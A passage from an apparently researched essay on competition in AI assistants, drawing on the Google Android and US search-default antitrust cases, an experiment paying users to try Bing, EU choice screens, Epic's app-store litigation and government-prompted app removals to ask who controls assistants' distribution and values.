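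Google attached conditions to that license. From 2011, phone makers that wanted the Play Store also had to preinstall Google's search app, and from 2012 its Chrome browser. They also had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved, even one without Google apps. In separate agreements, Google shared its advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile networks that preinstalled no rival search service. These agreements covered more than half of the devices with Google's Android sold in the European Economic Area between 2011 and 2016.

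Phone makers could still preinstall rival search apps under the Play Store license alone, and users could download them for free, but few did. The General Court, the EU's lower court, found that people tended to stay with what was already on the phone and rarely changed the search engine in their browser. Google said people preferred its services, but the judges found that it hadn't shown how far the quality of those services could explain this behavior.

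ChatGPT is a partial counterexample, since it gained more than a billion weekly users even though OpenAI didn't own a phone operating system. But it offered something the existing apps didn't. People have less reason to download a search app that does roughly what the installed one does, and the same will be true of assistants if they become more alike.

The ban on unapproved versions had the clearest effect on forks. Amazon had built one, Fire OS, and asked phone makers to produce devices that ran it. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon that this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Amazon could still sell Fire OS on its own tablets, but not through the companies that could have put it on many other devices. Alibaba, which now publishes the Qwen models, had also failed with an Android rival called Aliyun OS.

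Even without the ban, Amazon might have struggled. Fire OS had no Play Store, and throughout the period the case covers, Google kept adding functions to its private software instead of the public code. App developers relied on those functions, so many apps wouldn't work properly on a fork unless their developers paid to rewrite them. The courts didn't have to decide how well Fire OS would have done, because they considered it enough that Google's agreements had closed off much of its market.

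Google argued that incompatible versions could have ruined Android for app developers and users, and that preinstalling its search app paid for an operating system it gave away. The European Commission accepted that Google could demand compatibility on devices with its own apps, and acknowledged that Android had created opportunities for Google's competitors. But it objected to Google extending the demand to devices without those apps. The General Court found that Google hadn't proved it needed the preinstallation rules to recover its costs. The court also suggested that Google could have protected its reputation by reserving the name Android for approved devices.

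The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. In 2022 the General Court annulled the finding against the earlier revenue agreements, which had covered a phone maker's whole range of devices, and lowered the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court rejected Google's appeal on July 2, 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The first restrictions had begun more than 15 years earlier. The case gives Wu's criticism some support, because contracts strengthened Google's position in addition to any quality advantage it had.

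An open-weight model without access to email, payments or shops resembles Android without the Play Store. A developer could likewise publish a model's weights and keep improving the closed services around it, leaving altered versions further and further behind the official assistant. But models are easier to swap than operating systems. Nearly all of them accept ordinary language and many work with the same software, so a fork of Qwen doesn't need thousands of developers to rewrite their apps.

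### What kept browsers, servers and podcasts open

Other open technologies have left users or suppliers with more freedom. They differ from open-weight models mainly in who chooses the version and who controls what that version needs to be useful.

| Technology | Who usually chooses the version | What a new version needs | Who controls access to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phones | Phone maker | Apps and the functions they rely on | Largely Google |
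| Chromium browsers | User or device maker | Websites that work in it | No single company |
| Linux servers | Technical staff | Compatible server software | No single company |
| Podcast apps | Listener | Shows | Each publisher |
| AI agents | Agent's owner | Users, and permission to use accounts and shops | Phone makers, account providers and shops |

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on it in 2020, and Opera and Brave use it too. These companies can change a browser's defaults without losing access to the web, because websites follow shared standards. Edge searches with Microsoft's Bing by default, and Brave blocks many ads that Chrome shows. By contrast, apps that relied on Google's private functions could fail on Fire OS.

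Google still has a lot of influence over these browsers. When it changed Chromium's rules for extensions in a way that weakened ad blockers, other companies had to accept the change or maintain the old code themselves. In 2021 it also stopped them from using Chrome's service for syncing bookmarks and passwords. Use has also stayed concentrated despite the alternatives. In the Android case, Chrome accounted for about 75 percent of the use in Europe of mobile browsers that weren't tied to one operating system. Similarly, companies could build assistants with different values from an open model, and most people could still end up using the same one.

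Linux, an open-source operating system, has remained more open on servers than on phones, and LeCun finds support for his optimism about AI in the server case. Technical staff choose the system, compare versions and can usually move their software to another version. Many companies pay for its development, and anyone who distributes an altered version of the Linux kernel, its core, has to share the altered code. Android is also built on the Linux kernel, but the open code did little to stop Google from restricting phones, because Google controlled the apps and services on top.

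A company that runs an open model on its own servers is much like a company that runs Linux. Its staff can compare Kimi with Qwen and change the instructions. A person who opens an assistant on a phone is more like an Android user, who gets whatever the distributor has put together.

Podcasting is a consumer market in which suppliers have stayed separate from distributors. Each show publishes a feed, a small public file that lists its episodes and where to download them. Any app can read the feed, and the publisher keeps control of the recordings and can sell its own advertising. Apple ran the most important directory of shows for years, but listeners could follow the same shows in another app, and many apps let them export their list of subscriptions.

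Distributors have tried to draw podcasts away from open feeds, which any app can use. Spotify paid for exclusive shows, including Joe Rogan's from 2020, but Rogan's 2024 contract allowed the show back onto other services. YouTube, which hosts the recordings itself and chooses what to recommend, has attracted a large podcast audience. An open feed therefore lets a publisher offer a show on other apps, but listeners may not use those apps.

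For AI agents, the equivalent of a podcast feed would be a standard that lets any agent deal with any shop, along with a memory file that users could take to a competitor. Open weights provide neither. With both, a small developer might offer an agent with different values and still let its users book the same flights and order from the same shops. The developer would also need phone makers and email providers to give its agent the same access they give their own.

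## What do payments for search defaults show?

Google pays other companies tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in their browsers and on their phones. The payments show what being the default is worth to Google. Experiments and changes in the law give some idea of how many people would have chosen Google anyway, and how many would use another search engine if they had tried it.

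### What Google bought

A search typed into a browser's address bar goes to the default search engine. Google bought that position from Apple for the Safari browser, from Mozilla for Firefox, and from phone makers and mobile networks for Android devices. It gave them a share of the advertising revenue from these searches, and they agreed not to give the position to anyone else. Google paid about $26 billion under these deals in 2021. An economist testifying for Google revealed at trial in 2023 that Apple received about 36 percent of the revenue from searches in Safari.

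The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over these contracts in 2020. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, the federal judge who heard the case, ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one. A year later, in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta decided what Google had to change.

Mehta attributed only part of Google's success to the contracts. He called Google's search engine the best in the industry and noted that Microsoft, the owner of Bing, had been slow to adapt to smartphones. But the contracts covered the places where Americans made about half of their searches. Because rivals were shut out of those places, they got fewer searches and collected less of the data that a search engine needs to improve. Google, meanwhile, earned the profits that paid for the next round of contracts.

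### Who can pay the most for a default

A default is worth buying only if it brings in searches that the buyer wouldn't get otherwise. Suppose Google handles a fraction a of a browser's searches when it is the default, and would handle a smaller fraction b when it isn't. If Google gives the browser's owner a share s of its revenue, it keeps (1 − s) × a of what all the browser's searches could earn. Without the deal it pays nothing and keeps b. The deal is profitable when

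s < 1 − b/a

At 36 percent, the Safari deal paid for itself only if Google would otherwise have lost more than 36 percent of its revenue there. Google expected to lose much more. Mehta's 2024 opinion cites an internal projection from 2020 that Google would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if it lost the default. The formula also leaves out other reasons to pay, such as keeping data from rivals and giving Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

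A rival can make the same calculation but usually gets a smaller number. In an invented example, 40 million of a browser's users will use whichever engine is the default. Google earns $30 a year from each user, and its rival, which has fewer advertisers, earns $20. The default is then worth $1.2 billion a year to Google and $800 million to the rival. Google can win by offering slightly more than $800 million, which leaves it with nearly $400 million a year.

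The company that makes the most money from each user who stays with the default wins this auction. An equally well-liked search engine with fewer ads will lose, and one without ads can hardly bid. The browser's owner also has a reason to care about quality, since a bad search engine could drive away its customers. Google says quality was the main reason Apple chose it. The size of the payments can't show whether that's true, because Apple would have had a reason to sign the same contract whether it was choosing the best engine, the highest bidder or both.

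### What Mehta ordered

Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can't require phone makers to place any of these products to get the Play Store, and it can't make payment for one depend on placing another. It also can't make payments conditional on keeping a product in place for more than a year, or stop a partner from distributing a rival's search engine, browser or AI product. It has to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results while they build their own technology. The judgment lasts six years.

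But Google can keep paying for placement. Judge Mehta thought that banning the payments would do substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies that receive them. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a choice screen, a prompt that makes them pick from several options. He reasoned that courts should avoid dictating product design and that nobody had shown that choice screens increase competition among search engines.

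The order covers Gemini because AI had become important after the first trial. No witness at that trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing talked almost entirely about them. By then, Google had agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote its AI products. Perplexity had persuaded Motorola to preinstall its app on new phones, but the app wasn't on the home screen and users couldn't open it with a wake word.

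Under the order, a phone maker can accept Google's money for making Gemini the default assistant and still install Perplexity next to it. That is a change from the Android contracts, under which a phone maker could lose the Play Store for leaving out Google's search app. But if a phone has a single assistant button, only one company can have it at a time. Rivals can bid for it more often because of the one-year limit, but Google can still outbid them every year.

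### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. When Google gave notice in January 2026, its vice president for regulatory affairs wrote that people use Google "because they want to, not because they’re forced to" (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argued in its main brief, filed in May, that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the engine that gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue.

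The Justice Department and the states filed notices of their own appeals in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). They want the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but overturn its permission to keep sharing revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". In August, a group of economists and legal scholars filed a brief supporting the government, and so did DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that would benefit from a ban on the payments.

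The appeals court hasn't heard the case yet. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026. The government's final brief, dated October 21, still stated that the court had set no date. Mehta's ruling allowing the payments stands until the appeals court rules. The parties also still disagree about how to carry out the other remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the government of demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's order.

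### Paying people to try Bing

Much of this dispute is about what people would use if Google weren't the default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* with American desktop and laptop users. In March and April 2024, 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who used one engine consistently and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96 percent used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned those Google users to different groups.

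| Google users | People | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1 percent throughout |
| Active choice | 149 | Made them choose a default and helped them set it | 1.9 percent, up from 0.7 |
| Paid trial | 385 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made them choose | 31, 64 and 74 percent during the trial; 22 percent at the end of the study |
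| Default change | 136 | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73 percent during the two days; about 40 percent after four weeks |

Requiring Google users to choose a search engine had almost no effect. In the active choice group, 1.2 percent of them, about two people, switched to Bing. Because the group was so small, the true rate could be nearly 5 percent, but even that would hardly threaten Google.

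The paid trial had a much larger effect. Among people who accepted $10 to use Bing, 33 percent stayed with it when they had to choose again two weeks later, without further payment. They faced the same choice as the active choice group, except that they now knew what Bing was like. Their ratings of Bing's overall quality relative to Google's also rose by more than half a standard deviation, closing about a third of the original gap.

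In the default change group, 81 percent accepted the $10. Nobody reminded them to change back after the two days. Of those who had switched, 66 percent were still using Bing after one week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months.

The study also included 65 people who already used Bing. When the researchers made them choose a search engine, 14 percent moved to Google. Paying them to try Google first didn't raise that figure, presumably because they already knew what Google was like. But only 32 of these Bing users were in the active choice group, so 14 percent is four or five people.

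### Inattention and lack of experience

People can stay with a default for two reasons. Some would prefer an alternative but never get around to switching. Others consider switching but keep the default because they underestimate the alternative. A choice screen helps the first group, but the second will pick the familiar option again.

Comparing the groups separates the effect of experience from that of inattention. People in the active choice and paid trial groups all had to choose a search engine, but only those in the paid trial had first been offered money to use Bing. At the end of the study, 2.5 percent of the active choice group and 22 percent of the paid trial group were using Bing, and that difference reflects experience. People in the default change group had also tried Bing, for only two days, but they didn't have to choose again. About 40 percent of them were still using it after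 four weeks, and much of the difference between 22 and 40 percent reflects inattention. When the researchers asked people in this group why they were still on Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred it.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a mathematical model of the market. It includes a fraction φ of users who never reconsider their search engine, which they put at 34 percent. Let q be the fraction of the other users who would choose Bing. If the small cost of changing a setting is left out, Bing's share is

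(1 − φ) × q when Google is the default, and

φ + (1 − φ) × q when Bing is the default.

For Chrome users, q, the share who would choose Bing if they reconsidered their search engine, is only about 3 percent before they have tried Bing but 18 percent afterward. Since 66 percent reconsider, Bing's share once everyone has tried it is 0.66 × 18, or 12 percent, if Google is the default. With the same preferences but Bing as the default, the 34 percent who never reconsider use Bing too, and its share rises to 46 percent.

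In the model, making Bing the default cuts Google's share among desktop Chrome users from 98.7 to 54.2 percent. The formula for a profitable deal implies that Google could give up as much as 45 percent of its revenue from these users to prevent that, not far from the 36 percent it paid Apple. But desktop Chrome users differ from iPhone users, so the match may be partly luck.

The effort of switching hardly mattered. Allcott and colleagues put its cost at less than a cent per two weeks. Trying Bing also only slightly reduced the payment people wanted for using it. The typical Chrome user would have wanted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it and $2.99 afterward. But so many people were nearly indifferent between the two engines that this 21-cent drop was enough to change a lot of choices. The estimate of the drop is imprecise, and the true value could be anywhere from 4 to 58 cents.

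Learning also may not explain all of this. When Allcott and colleagues asked people why they had kept Bing after the paid trial, allowing more than one reason, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. The researchers found that the two explanations lead to almost the same predictions about market shares.

### What different remedies would do to search

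The researchers used the model to simulate remedies for the whole American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing. The last column is an estimate, in dollars, of how much better or worse off users would be.

| Remedy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 percent | $0 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6 percent | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in all browsers | 50.1 percent | −$72.93 |
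| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1 percent | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9 percent | +$0.01 |
| Everyone attentive, well informed and free to switch | 75.8 percent | +$5.92 |

If every user were attentive and well informed, Google would still keep about three quarters of the market, so Mulholland is right about most users. But Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent.

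Making Bing the default everywhere would have the largest effect, and it would make users worse off. A third of people wouldn't notice the change or wouldn't act on it, including some who strongly prefer Google. The size of the loss depends on the researchers' assumption that no one's preference is worth more than $25 per two weeks. With a cap of $50, the loss rises to about $110 a year.

Allcott and colleagues use this case to approximate a ban on Google's payments, because they expect Microsoft would then buy most of the defaults. But if Google is right that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine for its quality, they might keep it as the default without being paid. A ban would then change much less, and Google would save billions of dollars a year. The states' case for a ban therefore depends on what Apple would do, which an experiment on users can't show.

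The most promising remedy in the table would have people use Bing for two weeks and then choose a search engine. Google's share would fall by about 15 percentage points, and users would be no worse off because those who disliked Bing could switch. But the remedy would be awkward to impose, because a regulator would have to make hundreds of millions of people use a product most of them didn't choose, and decide which company would supply it.

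Mehta did order data sharing, but in the simulation it had almost no effect. The researchers estimate that if Bing had all of Google's data, people would click on its top result 24.8 percent of the time instead of 23.5 percent. They call this part of the analysis speculative because it extrapolates from searches that were new to Bing. The order also covers more than the click data they studied.

The experiment has other limits. It left out phones, where changing a default may be harder. The participants, who came from a website that pays people to take surveys, were younger and better educated than Americans in general and may have been unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The simulations also assume that Google wouldn't respond, for example by showing fewer ads. Three of the authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google.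 Microsoft also supplied some of the data.

### Choice screens in practice

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) examined three sets of remedies that regulators outside the United States have tried for search on Android phones. In Europe, new phones showed a choice screen, and Google's share hardly changed, much as in Allcott and colleagues' active choice group. Google lost considerably more market share in Russia, where users also got a choice screen, and in Turkey, where the competition authority stopped Google from requiring phone makers to use its search engine as the default. Yandex, a Russian company, was a serious rival in both countries. Russians in particular had used its search engine for years, so they already knew what it was like without a trial period.

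In March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets special rules for the largest platforms, extended choice screens to browsers on Android and Apple's iOS. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on Firefox by comparing its daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. The comparison assumes that the trends would have been similar without the law. From the fifteenth month on, Firefox use was 113 percent higher on iOS and 12 percent higher on Android than it would otherwise have been.

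The gap between the two systems probably has a lot to do with how Apple and Google carried out the same law. Apple showed the choice screen to everyone who opened its Safari browser on an updated device. Google showed it mainly on new or reset devices, and only if Chrome was the default. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33 to 68 percent among Android users who saw a choice screen.

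The design of the screens differed too. A person who picked Firefox on an Android phone would usually still find Chrome in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. Apple's first version let people put off the decision by tapping "Not Now". In December 2024, the tenth month of the law, iOS 18.2 removed that button, made people scroll through the whole list, and put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place on the home screen. The estimated effect on iOS was about 59 percent that month and about 98 percent three months later. Apple also showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default, so it's impossible to tell how much the new design contributed.

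Much of the apparent contrast between these results and those of Allcott and colleagues comes from how the two studies report them. Akesson and colleagues give the percentage growth of one small browser, whereas Allcott and colleagues give changes in percentage points of the whole market. In the American experiment, requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share among them from 0.7 to 1.9 percent. Bing's share nearly tripled, a larger relative increase than Firefox's, but Google still had 98 percent.

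Firefox also started small on iOS. Over the four years, including the period after the increase, it averaged about 870,000 daily users there across the EU, compared with 3.9 million on Android. The doubling on iOS therefore probably added fewer than a million daily users in a union of about 450 million people, and the 12 percent increase on Android may have added around 400,000. These figures are rough because a daily user here is an installed copy that runs on a given day, not a person.

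The type of product may explain some of the remaining difference. Many people knew Firefox from their computers, and switching browsers on a phone is a fairly modest change, since the new one opens the same websites. Akesson and colleagues had data only for Firefox, so they couldn't tell whether its new users came from Safari or Chrome, or from another small browser. If choice screens mostly moved people between small browsers, they would have done little to reduce the power of the default.

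Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also had a large role in the research. It supplied the data, employs two of the seven authors, and paid for an earlier project by four of the others. Mozilla benefits from evidence that choice screens work, but the data are more direct than a survey, and the sharp rise on iOS right after the rules took effect would be hard to explain any other way. On payments, Mozilla has the opposite interest, since it depends heavily on the money Google pays to be the default in Firefox.

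### From search engines to assistants

Inattention probably carries over to assistants, because it depends more on people than on the product. If a third of users never reconsider their search engine, a similar share may keep whatever assistant comes with their phone. Users could be even less likely to switch agents, because they would lose the agent's memory, whereas they lose almost nothing by switching search engines.

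Users may learn less from experience about an assistant's values than about a search engine's quality. Allcott and colleagues describe search engines as experience goods, meaning products whose quality people discover by using them. People can also discover an assistant's speed, skill and refusals this way. But a person who asks for a summary of a war can't see what the summary left out, and someone who buys the running shoes an agent recommended won't know which shops it ignored. An assistant's values are partly a credence good, which is economists' term for a product that buyers can't judge well even after using it, as with many car repairs.

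After two weeks with Bing, Google users in the experiment raised their rating of Bing's privacy relative to Google's by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, almost as much as the 0.53-point rise for overall quality. Two weeks of searching reveals very little about how a company handles personal data. These users seem to have liked Bing more than they expected and then given it credit for qualities they hadn't observed. People who enjoy using an AI assistant may come to trust its judgment in the same way.

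The other hint comes from a separate set of Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing. For half of the people offered that amount, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, so that the worst came first. People noticed the difference, clicking on the top link much less often and rating Bing lower than people who saw the normal results. Yet the reversal reduced Bing's share of their later searches by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. If so few people leave a search engine that puts its worst results first, a slight political slant in an assistant may not drive many away either.

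People do notice some slant, however, as Velez and colleagues found with their hidden instructions, so a trial period might help them reject an assistant with an obvious agenda. It would help less with subtle differences, especially if people simply get used to an assistant's outlook. It hardly matters whether someone has discovered that Bing is a good search engine or just got used to it, but the distinction matters a great deal with values, because a person who is used to a slant may stop noticing it.

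ChatGPT's success is the best argument against applying the lessons of search to AI. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 it had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market and Gemini had 7 percent. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app received 140 million, even though Google owned Android, Chrome and the leading search engine.

Gemini's later gains on ChatGPT fit the search evidence better, but Google's control of distribution can't explain all of them, because its models had also improved substantially. Defaults should matter more as assistants become more alike, since 21 cents was enough to change so many choices between Google and Bing. OpenAI has also sought distribution, through partnerships with Apple, Microsoft, T-Mobile and Yahoo. ChatGPT now benefits from inattention too, because hundreds of millions of people open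 it out of habit.

ChatGPT grew without being a default, but its market was still concentrated. Google's March 2025 estimates cover six assistants, and ChatGPT had 71 percent of their combined queries. These estimates give an effective number of value-setters, N, of 1.9.

What a company gets for its money depends on the kind of deal. If Google pays Samsung to make Gemini the phone's assistant, Google writes the instructions and sets the values for everyone who doesn't switch. If a phone maker instead puts another company's model inside its own assistant, as Apple does with Gemini in Siri, the phone maker can keep control of the instructions. A company that pays for search placement mainly wants advertising revenue. An assistant's owner can also get subscriptions, fees from shops and a growing memory of each user. It also gets to decide what the assistant refuses and recommends, even if it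 doesn't care about that power when it bids.

Models that are cheaper to run could raise these bids. In the earlier example of a free assistant, lower running costs raised the owner's profit from $30 to $45 per user. If a default brings in 40 million users, the most the owner could afford to pay for it rises from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year. A developer that gives its model away earns little or nothing from the people who use it, so it has almost nothing to bid with, however good the model is or however much people would like its values. The model's best chance of becoming a default is for a distributor to adopt it and run it under the distributor's own instructions.

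## What do app store and messaging cases show about control over AI?

A developer that can't afford to pay for default placement can still offer people an app. On a phone, the app usually has to come through Apple's App Store or Google's Play Store, though some assistants also reach people inside messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The companies that own these stores and messaging apps can charge fees, refuse entry or set content rules. Courts and regulators have spent years limiting the fees and refusals, but they have mostly not limited the content rules, which bear most directly on a model's values.

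An app store can exclude an assistant by charging a high enough fee, much as it can by refusing to list it. Suppose users pay $20 a month for an assistant that costs its developer $15 a month per user to run. A 30 percent fee takes $6, so the developer loses $1 a month on every subscriber. If the store's owner sells its own assistant there, it keeps the fee.

### Fees and links in Epic v. Apple

Apple and Google review apps before admitting them to their stores and can remove them later. Both companies long charged up to 30 percent on digital purchases, made developers use the store's payment system, and restricted what developers could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, broke these rules by adding its own payment option to the game. Apple and Google removed Fortnite, and Epic sued both companies.

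TechSpot's *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court* reports that the 2021 ruling in the Apple case mostly favored Apple. But the judge found that Apple broke California's unfair competition law by stopping developers from pointing users to other ways to pay. According to the Federalist Society, her 75-word order required Apple to allow buttons and links to those options, and didn't mention commissions.

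IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports that Apple allowed the links in January 2024 and charged 12 to 27 percent on purchases made through them. Developers also had to pay a card processor, so most had little reason to add a link. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but thought a permanent ban on commissions went too far.

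Apple may now charge for the costs of supporting links, but only after the judge approves a rate. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that Apple has proposed 15 percent for standard apps, 10 percent for subscription renewals and 5 percent for small developers, while Epic argues for zero. As of mid-November, the judge hadn't set a rate, so Apple was collecting nothing.

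The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on January 11, 2027, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The justices agreed to consider only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that doesn't mention what the company did. Whatever the ruling, Apple will have to keep allowing links, and the case won't force it to admit rival stores to American iPhones.

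On a $20 subscription bought through a link, Apple's cut would be $5.40 at the old 27 percent rate and $3 at the proposed standard rate. That difference could decide whether a small assistant breaks even. But Apple's content rules would apply to the assistant whatever the rate.

### Rival stores in Epic v. Google

Epic won more from Google. In December 2023 a jury found against Google, which had discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling other app stores and tried to hide it, according to the Ars Technica story excerpted in TagTeam's *Third-party app stores coming to Google Play next week*. Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside the Play Store and to share Play's catalog of apps with them. An appeals court upheld the order in 2025. It also approved a provision that lets Google charge rival stores only a reasonable fee based on costs, according to JURIST's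 *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google*.

Google and Epic then settled, and in March 2026 they asked Donato to replace the order with terms they had negotiated. They withdrew the request on July 15 because he wasn't prepared to approve it, according to the law firm REVERA's *Google Opens the Google Play Catalogue to Third-Party App Stores*. MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026) reports that their settlement otherwise stands.

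The original order took full effect on July 22. The first rival store inside the American Play Store was Aptoide, a Lisbon company that Google had pushed out more than a decade earlier (Popa, 2026, *Google had to open the Play Store. Lisbon got there first*). In August a judge gave Google a week to make rival stores easier to find (Campbell, 2026, *Google must make it easier to install alternative app stores, judge orders*).

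A rival store pays Google $5,000 for a security review and $5,000 a year for access to the catalog, which it can offer only to users in the United States. These fees are small for a company but large for a volunteer project. The court order expires around November 1, 2027, according to RevenueCat, which sells software for managing app subscriptions, so a new store has less than a year left to build an audience under the court's protection.

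Google has meanwhile cut its own fees. Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute* lists a 10 percent fee on subscriptions, plus 5 percent for developers in the United States, Britain and most of Europe who use Google's billing. The developer of an assistant with a $20 monthly subscription would pay Google $2 a month per subscriber, or $3 with the billing fee.

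### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act has pushed both companies in the same direction. Apple has had to allow rival app stores on European iPhones since March 2024. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million for restricting what developers could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Apple appealed.

The Commission had accused Google of a similar violation a month earlier, and Google could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its global revenue, PYMNTS reports. Google now lets developers in Europe lead users to outside offers, including apps that Play doesn't install, but Google's *Enrolling in the external offers program* states that the company still charges service fees.

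### Whether the remedies loosened content rules

Google's *Play developers' app and game listings in the US* confirms that rival stores in the United States can set their own content policies. But when someone picks an app from the shared catalog, the download still runs through Google Play on the usual terms and Google collects its fee, so the catalog offers only apps that Google has already accepted. If Google expels an assistant from Play, a rival store can't offer it through the catalog and would have to distribute the app itself. The store must also meet Google's safety requirements to stay in the program.

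In Europe, Apple checks iPhone apps from rival stores against a shorter list of rules than it uses for its own App Store, covering only security and basic safety. In February 2025 one of those stores, AltStore PAL, released Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography. Apple bans such apps from the App Store, but it approved Hot Tub under the shorter list and publicly objected to having to do so. An assistant that breaks Apple's rules on taste could probably reach European iPhones the same way.

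Few people seem to use these routes. Epic aimed for 100 million installations of its mobile store by the end of 2024 and reported about 29 million, even with Fortnite to attract users. Nobody publishes a reliable count of people who get an assistant from a rival store. Mainland China is the big exception, because Google Play doesn't operate there and Android users rely on stores run by phone makers and Chinese internet companies. Those stores have to follow the Chinese state's rules.

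Google will also require developers to verify their identity before people can install their apps on Android phones that come with Google's apps, even when the apps come from a website instead of Google's store, according to 9to5Google's *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading*. The requirement will start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in other countries from 2027, according to Wombatech's *Google will require developer verification for Android apps outside the Play Store* (2025).

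Google compares this to an airport ID check, which confirms a traveler's identity without searching their bags. Google's check doesn't restrict what an assistant may say, but a developer who wants to give people in a dictatorship an uncensored assistant may have good reasons not to give a legal name and address to a company with offices in that country. Google has since promised to let experienced users install unverified apps after seeing a series of warnings.

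### Removals under pressure

Governments have repeatedly got apps removed, and in some cases the stores acted without a court order.

| App | Source of pressure | What happened in the stores | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKmap.live, which tracked police in Hong Kong (2019) | Chinese state media | Apple removed it | Its website |
| Parler, a social network popular with the American right (2021) | Outcry over violent posts around the attack on the US Capitol | Apple and Google removed it; Apple readmitted it that spring | Nothing at first, because Amazon stopped hosting it |
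| Smart Voting, from the Russian opposition (2021) | Russian threats to prosecute local staff | Apple and Google removed it in Russia | A website that Russia was trying to block |
| ICEBlock, which mapped sightings of US immigration agents (2025) | The US attorney general | Apple removed it | Copies already on phones |
| DeepSeek in South Korea (2025) | The privacy regulator | DeepSeek suspended downloads for over two months | The website, installed copies and open weights |

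Apple said it removed HKmap.live and ICEBlock because people could use them to harm officers. A safety rule can thus give a company a reason to do what a government wants, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company acted for safety or to satisfy the government.

In August 2023, shortly before China's new rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store. This made assistants without state approval much harder to get on an iPhone in China, whatever their values.

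While DeepSeek's app was suspended in South Korea, new users couldn't download it, but anyone could still download R1's weights, and a Korean company could have put them into its own app. Open weights make it hard to remove a model from a country, but they don't help much if the app store also rejects every app that behaves like the banned one.

### What the stores require of AI apps

Google makes developers responsible for what the AI in their apps produces. It requires chatbot and image-generation apps to prevent restricted content, such as material that exploits children or helps deceive people, and to let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. Developers must also do "rigorous testing" of their models, according to Gizchina's *Google Play Restricts Inappropriate Content in Generative AI Apps*. The policy doesn't cover a social media app that displays AI-made images but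 has no tool for making them.

Apple also requires developers to take chatbots into account when they answer the questionnaire that determines an app's age rating, according to the software testing company QAwerk's *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*. A support bot with scripted answers can therefore get a lower rating than one that will discuss anything. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* explains that apps must get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that Apple had repeatedly rejected an app under this rule for not explaining clearly enough what data it sent and to whom.

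The data rule slightly favors open models. QAwerk reads it as covering any model outside the developer's organization, so a developer that runs an open model on its own servers may not have to ask for permission, while one that sends the same prompt to OpenAI does.

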